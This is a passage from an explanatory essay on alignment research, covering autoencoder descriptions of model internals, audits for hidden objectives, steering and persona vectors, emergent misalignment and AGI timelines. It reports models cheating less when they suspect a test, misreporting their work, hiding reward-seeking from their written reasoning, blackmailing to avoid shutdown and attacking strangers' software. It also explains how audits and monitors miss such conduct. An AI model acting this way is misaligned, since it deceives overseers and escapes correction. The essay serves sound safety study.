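The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a code in which "cheese" meant that the user was angry. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes made the rebuilt representations only slightly worse, so the descriptions seem to convey information mainly through their ordinary meaning.

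In some tests, the researchers also checked whether the descriptions revealed facts they knew a representation should contain, such as a user's occupation that was clear from the conversation. The descriptions got better at this during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

Many details in the descriptions were false. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a famous chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and distrust individual details.

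The most convincing check on the descriptions came from a bug in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In the descriptions, the model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were still in the original language. Anyone could confirm this by reading the data, whether or not they trusted the descriptions.

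### Right about the theme, wrong about the claim

For safety, a single detail can matter more than the theme. For example, "the model plans to tell the user that the test failed" and "the model plans not to tell the user that the test failed" have the same theme.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the descriptions can help a monitor pick out the true account of a representation. The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other representations. Against fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims falsified, it won 56–64% of comparisons, where guessing would win 50%. This is probably because training rewards a description for distinguishing one representation from another but doesn't directly reward it for being true.

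More training may not fix this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also include more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, but they used different models and a different measure. Chen then had each description stand for a range of possible representations instead of just one, which kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

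*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims by letting the method draw on several layers and positions, along with other changes. The paper evaluated the method on tasks an auditor might have, such as determining whether a hint had misled a model or detecting that the model had fabricated something without saying so. Performance on every task improved early in training but later declined on some, so a developer who trained only for the best reconstruction score could end up with a worse auditing tool.

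### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to seek high scores from the reward models that developers use in training, including by exploiting their supposed flaws. For example, they trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, and it then added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

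Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, looked at autoencoder features and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team failed. It had no training data and could only exchange messages with the model.

The fourth team's result is only weak evidence against the value of conversation, because it came from a single team that lacked two things at once. The training data probably helped the other teams a great deal, since it described the supposed flaws in plain English. Talking to the model was also more useful than the result suggests. When researchers had the model write the user's side of a dialogue, it revealed information it had learned to hide as the assistant.

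Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a version of the task to AI agents. Agents that could use the natural language autoencoder were better at finding the cause of the model's behaviour than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data. This is an advance because outside auditors often lack that data. But in both studies somebody had planted an objective and the investigators had good reason to expect one, while an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

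### When the model knows it is a test

Audits and interviews are tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported a quick experiment on Anthropic's latest model. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice told the model at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

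| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing a model cheat at least once needs eight runs if the model cheats in 34% of them, and 42 if it cheats in 7%. If the model never cheats when it suspects a test, adding more runs that it suspects are tests won't help.

The author calls the result very tentative. The added line also hints that people care how the model gets its answer, so Fable 5.2 may just have been better than Fable 5.1 at taking the hint, which would be less worrying than a model that behaves only when watched. But in some of the runs that looked honest, Fable 5.2 had falsely claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. At first, peralice believed the claim and suspected that the automated graders had made a mistake.

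OpenAI has the same problem. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, didn't consider the model's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model showed more awareness of being tested. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

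### Suspicions the model doesn't mention

One of OpenAI's measures counts how often a model reasons in its chain of thought about how a grader will score it. The measure misses cases where a model suspects it is being graded but doesn't write that down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6.

In one safety test, Anthropic checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't, and its written reasoning never suggested that the story was fake. But a description of its representations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

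To measure this more widely, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if an automated grader found it in any of the descriptions. Checking so many descriptions could easily produce false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of transcripts with no test awareness. In practice, it flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It found awareness more often in real tests, including ones where the model almost never said it suspected a test.

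The same method revealed unspoken reasoning about rewards. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the hidden instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In a similar situation, a version of o3 had written out its reasons for ignoring a user, but with Opus 4.6 the evidence was only in the representations. The researchers then edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's representations. It gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the description had identified something the model was using.

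None of this gives direct access to what a model believes, so researchers also need cases where they have some idea of the right answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies Activation Oracles to a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given the trait they want to study. The researchers ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then repeat the question with the two options reversed, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever option comes last.

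Anthropic's researchers found that making a test more realistic lowered the test awareness their autoencoder measured in the model. Evaluators could therefore use the autoencoder to improve a test before trusting the results. But if they kept rewriting the test until the autoencoder detected no awareness, they might end up with one that the model still recognized as a test.

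## Steering a model through its concepts

If human-like concepts guide what a model does, people should be able to change its behaviour through those concepts. They can tell the model what they want, train it on written principles, or change its internal numbers to strengthen or weaken a concept. Success is useful in itself and is also evidence that the model uses the concept.

### Telling the model what to do

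People now routinely steer AI models by giving them instructions, though few expected this to work. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* points out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* imagined programmers giving an AI a formal criterion of success and leaving it to search for a solution. A slightly wrong criterion could be disastrous, because the first solution to meet it might involve turning the planet into paperclips. Today programmers ask for code in plain English, and the model usually understands what they mean. The post argues that this removes one way AI could cause a catastrophe, though a model might still have hidden goals.

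*Natural language alignment* proposes giving a model the research on alignment and asking it to be aligned in the sense those researchers are trying to describe. Like the short pointer suggested to Bensinger, this approach relies on pretraining to supply the details. One commenter warned that a planning system built around the language model might exploit the model's mistakes.

An instruction also works only if the model follows it, and other people can give instructions too. A web page the model reads may contain an instruction to ignore its user. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to steer a model without relying on the text it is given.

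### Adding a direction

To alter a model directly, researchers take the direction v, the average representation of examples with a trait minus the average without it, and change each representation h to

h′ = h + αv

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, the first rising with flattery and the second with length. Two flattering replies have representations (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average (5, 4). Two plain replies have (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). Subtracting the plain average from the flattering one gives v = (3, 1), where the 3 is the difference in flattery and the 1 is the difference in length. Because the flattering examples happened to be slightly longer, steering with v will also lengthen the replies.

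Suppose a user asks what day a meeting is, and the model's representation is (2, 3). The model's next word will be either "Tuesday", which always scores 6, or "Wonderful", which scores x, the first number in the representation. The probability of "Wonderful" is 1 / (1 + e^(6−x)).

| α | Altered representation | Probability of "Wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2) | 0.09% |
| 0 | (2, 3) | 1.8% |
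| 1 | (5, 4) | 27% |
| 2 | (8, 5) | 88% |
| 5 | (17, 8) | 99.998% |

With α at 1, the model sometimes gives a compliment before it names the day. With α at 5, it is almost certain to write "Wonderful". Since the researcher adds v at every token, the model will probably write "Wonderful" again and never name the day.

Real networks also break down because steering gives their later layers values unlike those they received in training. In the example, the first number ranged from 1 to 6, so the later layers never learned to handle 17. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a network's normal representations lie on or near a surface formed by training, and that later layers become less reliable as steering moves representations away from that surface.

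The useful range of α can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, toward misbehavior on 313 requests. With α at 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one counted as misaligned. Only 63 answers were coherent with α at 3, and only four with α at 5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the right strength may also vary from one prompt to the next.

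### Persona vectors

In 2025 Anthropic automated this method for character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. A researcher describes the trait in English, and a language model writes five instructions that encourage it, five that discourage it, and a set of questions. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model discards answers that don't fit their instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations on the two sets of remaining answers. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reused the procedure with 20 questions and ten answers for each pairing of instruction and question, which gave 1,000 answers of each kind before filtering.

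Anthropic worked with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It focused on evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), and also tried traits such as humour and optimism. A positive steering coefficient α strengthened a trait and a negative one weakened it. Researchers can also monitor a trait by checking how far a model's representations have moved along the trait's vector.

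When Anthropic used a negative α to suppress a trait that a model had learned in training, the model also did worse on a test of general knowledge. Adding the trait's vector during training and removing it afterwards did much less damage. This is probably because the vector already supplied the trait, so training did not have to change the network's weights as much to produce it.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extended the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if it was weak but the vector could strengthen it, and intractable if the method failed. In Qwen, 24 traits were natural, 28 steerable and one intractable. Steering had the most effect on traits that the models' training discouraged, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. One of the two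 models scored all the answers, although its scores followed a similar pattern to another judge's on the three traits they checked.

gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples, so the researchers could not compute an evil vector by averaging over them. Instead, they took one from a retrained copy of the model and added it to the original. This steered the original towards evil behaviour, although it still sometimes refused in its chain of thought. A model can therefore have an internal direction for evil even if it refuses to write evil examples. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for finding out how a model's behaviour is organised than for controlling it.

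### Why words usually steer better

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared altering a model directly with giving it instructions, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. In each of four settings, they tried to get 500 concepts into the model's answers to ordinary requests. Another model gave each answer up to 2 points for including the concept, 2 for addressing the request and 2 for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the request scores zero.

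They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | Steering (out of 2) | Detection (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference of averages, v | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.165 | 0.695 |

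The vector v detected a concept as well as any alternative but was poor at steering the model with that concept. Evidently, a direction can track a concept closely without being a good way to make the model use it.

Two papers from 2026 report better results for direct alteration. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute part of the autoencoders' failure to bad labels. They relabelled features using the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and the best features then steered nearly as well as LoRA. Prompting the model with instructions still worked better, which they find unsurprising because developers train models to follow instructions. They describe feature steering as controlled damage that is useful in research but less useful in a product.

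Heyman and Vandeputte found a reason why words work better. When a model follows an instruction to flatter someone, its representations change a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas the standard method adds the same αv everywhere. A person who wants to flatter you also picks the moment, and doesn't put a compliment in the middle of a date. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the representation:

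h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

w, b and v were trained at every layer to reproduce the changes that a successful instruction causes. The table gives average scores out of 100 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each method adjusted so that the model's responses are as coherent as they are with instructions.

| Model | Ordinary persona vector | New method | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
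| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The new method also beat instructions on the tested parts of AxBench, scoring 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger Gemma. Results on formatting rules were mixed. The larger Gemma got the format right 86% of the time with instructions and 72% with the best version of the new method.

Directly altering a model's internals became about as effective as prompting it, mainly by reproducing the effects that prompts have inside the model. This supports the case for early fluency, because naming a concept is the most effective way to invoke it. But safety researchers most want a control that works on a model that resists instructions, and a method trained on answers that follow instructions may not provide one.

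### How bad code made a model malicious

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant put security holes in the code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about a fifth of the time on a chosen set of questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on the same kind of code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

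Training a model on wrong advice in one subject can also make it misbehave in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user wanted ideas for making money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had similar effects on OpenAI's o3-mini, which sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it was playing a "bad boy" persona.

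To find the cause, the OpenAI team used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose strength had risen most during the harmful training, then added each one's direction to the original GPT-4o. The feature with the largest effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their bad behaviour. Several of the other features with the largest effects represented sarcasm.

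Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that the harmful examples strengthened the characters who would behave that way. Bayes' rule shows roughly how this could happen. Suppose a careful assistant would put in a security hole 1% of the time and a villain would do so 50% of the time. Each bad example then multiplies the odds of the villain by 50. If the assistant started out 10,000 times more likely than the villain, the villain would be about 12 times more likely after three examples. Real training is much slower, but it moves in the same direction.

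A character who sabotages code but is otherwise kind would fit the examples just as well. But people rarely write about such characters, so the model probably gives this one much lower odds to begin with. In the version with the security class, a careful assistant would also write the insecure code, so the examples don't make the villain more likely than the careful assistant.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

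This is some of the best evidence that human-like concepts organise a model's behaviour. The fault spread from code to conversation because, in human writing, people who do one bad thing in secret tend to do others. The match isn't exact, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but varies from question to question. But the same evidence counts against the idea that human concepts make a model safe, because AlphaZero, which never learned from human writing, has no concept of a villain to act out.

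The researchers could detect the problem and reverse it. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on tests for misalignment. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its malicious answers. Wang and colleagues admit that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was and which part of training had caused it.

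### Training on written principles

If a few thousand bad examples can make a model act like a villain, a good description of a decent character might make it act decently. Anthropic has worked on this since 2022. In its original method, a model criticised and rewrote its own replies according to a list of principles, and developers trained it on the rewritten versions. The model then compared pairs of replies, and developers used its choices instead of human ones to train the reward model.

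*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and says it plays a crucial role in training. Earlier versions listed standalone rules. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the new one explains the reasons behind its principles to help Claude apply them in new situations. For example, a model that understands why a rule forbids giving out someone's address could apply the same reason to a photograph of their front door, which the rule doesn't cover.

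OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

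Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is a serious weakness if models are supposed to learn judgement from these examples, because when several principles support the same answer, the example can't show which one should take priority if they conflict.

There is little public evidence of how well either document works. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and is looking for training methods that would build the principles into their behavior. OpenAI had tested how well models followed an earlier version, and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes the early results as an improvement. But models improve for many reasons, so a rising score doesn't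 show that the principles caused it. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the principles and one without, and compare them in situations the document never mentions.

The clearest known effect is on what Claude can recite. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite long passages about its own values that weren't in its instructions. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the text came from a document used in training. So the training had put the principles into the model, but reciting principles doesn't show that a model follows them. The constitution came out in January 2026, and by July Mythos 5 was attacking strangers' software. Later Claude models did far better in the replays, though nobody has published how much of the improvement came from the constitution.

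### What steering can show about motives

Adding a direction shows only that the model behaves a certain way when pushed, just as a doctor can make your leg kick by tapping your knee, whether or not you wanted to kick. Subtracting a direction is usually more informative. The misaligned copies of GPT-4o stopped giving malicious answers when researchers subtracted the toxic persona direction, so the persona was probably part of the reason they had given those answers. The researchers kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, so the malicious answers didn't stop just because the model was broken.

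None of this shows that a motive will last. The effect of a steering vector ends when the researcher stops adding it. Retraining lasts longer, but if 120 examples can remove a villainous character, a modest amount of later training might remove a decent one too. Training that rewards results is an obvious threat, since it can teach a model to please its grader.

A model can also do serious harm without malice. Mythos 5's attack seems to have been aimed at finishing its assignment, so a monitor that looked only for malice might have missed it. There is some reason to hope that such a monitor would have caught it, because Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0% on their main test for misalignment. Developers could repeat these measurements after each stage of training to see whether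 a model's character is changing, but they would first have to know which features to measure.

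## How long the study period is and how to use it

The study period began in 2020, with GPT-3, if fluency means writing passable English on almost any subject. If it means answering questions and following instructions, a better starting point is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By December 2026, researchers had had between four and six and a half years to study fluent systems. The period ends when AI becomes superintelligent, and forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when that will be.

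### When it might end

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Models are much weaker where nobody can quickly check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

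After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president announced that the AGI era had begun. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg disagreed, doubting that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, an AI that can do most economically valuable mental work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Legg forecasts "minimal AGI", a much lower bar than superintelligence. In September he still put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. In late November he raised that to over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

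| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028 (provisionally 65%) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least equals the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion takes AI past every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

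Legg and Erdil both work at Google DeepMind. Their forecasts could both be right, because an AI with ordinary human abilities might arrive in 2027 and still take more than a decade to automate everything.

Earlier in 2026, Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that he changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics. Critics point out that AI has proved theorems without showing that it can ask deep new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where a company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. Someone can find good recipes by being very persistent and borrowing ideas from neighbouring fields, as AI already does in mathematics. The comparison is imperfect, because a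 computer can check a proof cheaply, whereas testing a training recipe may require an expensive experiment.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil says the main disagreement is over whether better AIs could keep finding more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computers and data. If they could, they might make ten years of progress in six months, but Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks AI will probably automate AI research completely in 2027.

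Measured from ChatGPT's release, the study period is more than half over if Patel is right, but less than a quarter over if it lasts until Erdil's median date for full automation.

### Why calendar years mislead

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted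 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that points the same way. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. But the experiment covered only one task, which was unusually easy to score.

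Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If each contributed half of the old pace, and computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. A simple model of this is

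pace of algorithmic progress = k · √(research work × computing power for experiments)

where k is a constant. With the same computing power, tripling the pace takes nine times as much research work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

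What matters for safety is how much research people can finish before superintelligence:

safety research completed = years left at the old pace × speed-up of safety research / speed-up of AI progress

Say six years are left at the old pace and AI progress doubles, so that only three calendar years remain. If safety research also doubles in speed, researchers lose nothing. But some safety work can't go much faster, because people have to think about the results or wait for problems to show up in ordinary use. If that is half the work, and AI makes the other half ten times as fast, the whole speeds up by

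1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

Safety researchers then complete about 5.5 years' worth of research. If AI progress became four times as fast while safety research stayed at 1.8 times as fast, they would complete only 2.7 years' worth. The difference in speed may be smaller than this, since companies also have to wait for experiments when they try to make AI more capable.

### Soares's prediction about programming

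In the 2022 exchange, Christiano pressed Nate Soares to say what would count against his view. Soares said he didn't expect language models to reach fully automated programming or engineering. He said he would be surprised if tools like Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested code as a programmer typed, improved smoothly until they could handle "fully-automated programming of complex projects like twitter".

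Progress since then has been fast and fairly steady. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes successfully half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that software time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, and Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR's tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

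A time horizon of a day or two is still far shorter than building Twitter would take. If a project required 20 such tasks, and a model had a 50% chance on each and never corrected a mistake, the model would finish the project about once in a million attempts. Real agents test their work and try again, so their chances are much better. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all the research code on Jan Leike's team at Anthropic, though people still decided which research was worth doing. Nobody has shown that Soares's condition, read strictly, is met. But the gap has shrunk so much and so steadily that he should already be fairly surprised.

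This supports Christiano's view that programming skill lies on a continuum, and that language models were moving along it. It is weaker evidence about whether powerful AI will be safe. Soares thought some engineering was so hard that any system able to do it would already be dangerous, and the models that now write large programs can also break into computer networks. Developers also trained these models heavily by reinforcement learning, so they aren't simply better versions of the 2022 Copilot. And a working program doesn't show whether the model that wrote it has other goals.

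### What carries over to the next model

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, most findings about a model come out after its successor does, so their value depends on how well they apply to later models.

*Alignment is not solved*, an essay Leike published in January 2026, offers some good news about this. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had worried him because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He described his worries in a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic, but says they have not held up.

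Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. A modest amount of training data cut behaviour such as blackmail to almost nothing in Sonnet 4.5, and it remained that rare in later models.

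Six months after the essay, Mythos 5 attacked strangers' software. This is consistent with the audits, which tested other situations, but it shows that a good record on known failures is weak evidence about new ones. Leike also thought test awareness had played only a minor part in the improvement. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had found and removed a dataset that caused much of the test awareness, and the resulting model was less aware of tests and better behaved. Later models from Anthropic and OpenAI recognise tests more often, so audits of them are less reliable. Written reasoning has also become less reliable.

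Researchers can test transfer in advance by developing a probe or a training fix on today's models, writing down how well they expect it to work before the next model comes out, and then applying it unchanged to that model. They could also do this retrospectively, by developing the method on models from 2024 and testing it on those from 2026. Even ten successes in a row would leave a lot of doubt, because a method that fails on 26% of new models would still have about a 5% chance of working on all ten.

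No sequence of existing models includes the step to one that people can't supervise. Researchers imitate that step by having a weak model teach a stronger one, and score the result by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 78%, and the same student would score 90% if trained on correct answers, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. These experiments are useful practice for supervising a superintelligence, but the student normally has no reason to deceive its teacher.

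Developers can also rehearse with model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, suggests using them to check whether developers' training and oversight would catch the flaw. He expects this to become the strongest evidence that a training method is safe, because developers will eventually have to use methods on models whose behaviour they can't judge directly.

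### How much of the difficulty is still ahead

Hubinger and Leike both think that current models are fairly well aligned and that the hard part of alignment hasn't started. They differ in how reassuring they find current models' alignment.

At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the probability of three ways a model's motives might go catastrophically wrong. Pretraining alone might create a model with bad goals (5–10%). Reinforcement learning might bring out a bad character the model had learned to imitate (10–15%). Developers might also train models so heavily on long projects in the real world that the models develop goals of their own (20–25%). He has since lowered the estimate for pretraining to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text have remained predictors as they have grown larger.

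Bad characters have appeared, but so far they have been easy to spot. Hubinger fears that this will change as models improve. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so training favours simpler characters, such as the melodramatic AIs of fiction. A stronger model can play a superintelligence convincingly, and training may then favour that character, which would be much better at hiding bad intentions.

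He worries most about training models on long projects, which developers had barely begun to do when he wrote. Training a model to run a business profitably for a year would reward it for gathering money and influence and for not letting anyone shut it down. If it came to want those things for their own sake, it would have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changed its goals. We can't learn much about how likely this is by studying today's assistants.

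Leike still supports his 2022 plan to have a trustworthy AI do the alignment research that a superintelligence will require. The AI need only be about as good at that research as people are, so people can check its work. He expects it to come from a series of small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go. Hubinger supports the plan but doubts that it lets people put off the hard problems. They might have to solve some of them before they can trust the AI, and the AI might not have time to solve the rest.

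Leike admits that hard tasks without clear right answers, which he calls fuzzy tasks, are a large gap. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on them and made little progress. One reader of his essay argued that researchers make fuzzy judgements throughout their work, from what to plot to which result looks interesting, and that copies of one AI will tend to get them wrong in the same way. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. Ten copies of a model with the same blind spot could all miss it 30% of the time.

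In 2026, Roger Dearnaley, who has followed AI safety since 2009, tried to estimate the total work needed to solve alignment. He used Chris Olah's scale, on which alignment might be as hard as making steam engines safe, as hard as the Apollo programme, or harder.

| Project | Estimated work in person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
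| AI safety so far | 3,600–27,000 |

Dearnaley guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. If the work so far amounts to 10,000 person-years, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000, more than steam engines needed but far less than Apollo. The person-year figures are rough because he got them by asking Claude and ChatGPT, which didn't always agree. The total also depends on the 10–20% figure, which is his own judgement.

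He has become more optimistic, largely because of language models. They already contain detailed knowledge of what people value, and they use our vocabulary. They also play many characters instead of pursuing one fixed goal, so a flawed model might act against people in 1% of conversations rather than all of them. People have some experience of building reliable institutions out of unreliable members, but using copies of a model to check one another depends on the copies failing at different times. In one set of replays, Mythos 5 attacked in every run, so other copies of it would have been unreliable checks.

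Dearnaley adds that even a superintelligence that isn't a language model could consult one about human values. It would still have to care about the answer, and MIRI's side said all along that this was the difficult part. Dearnaley doesn't expect the work to be finished in time. He assumes 5 to 20 years are left, and wants the field to more than double its growth rate and, if possible, to get extra time.

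### Models as safety researchers

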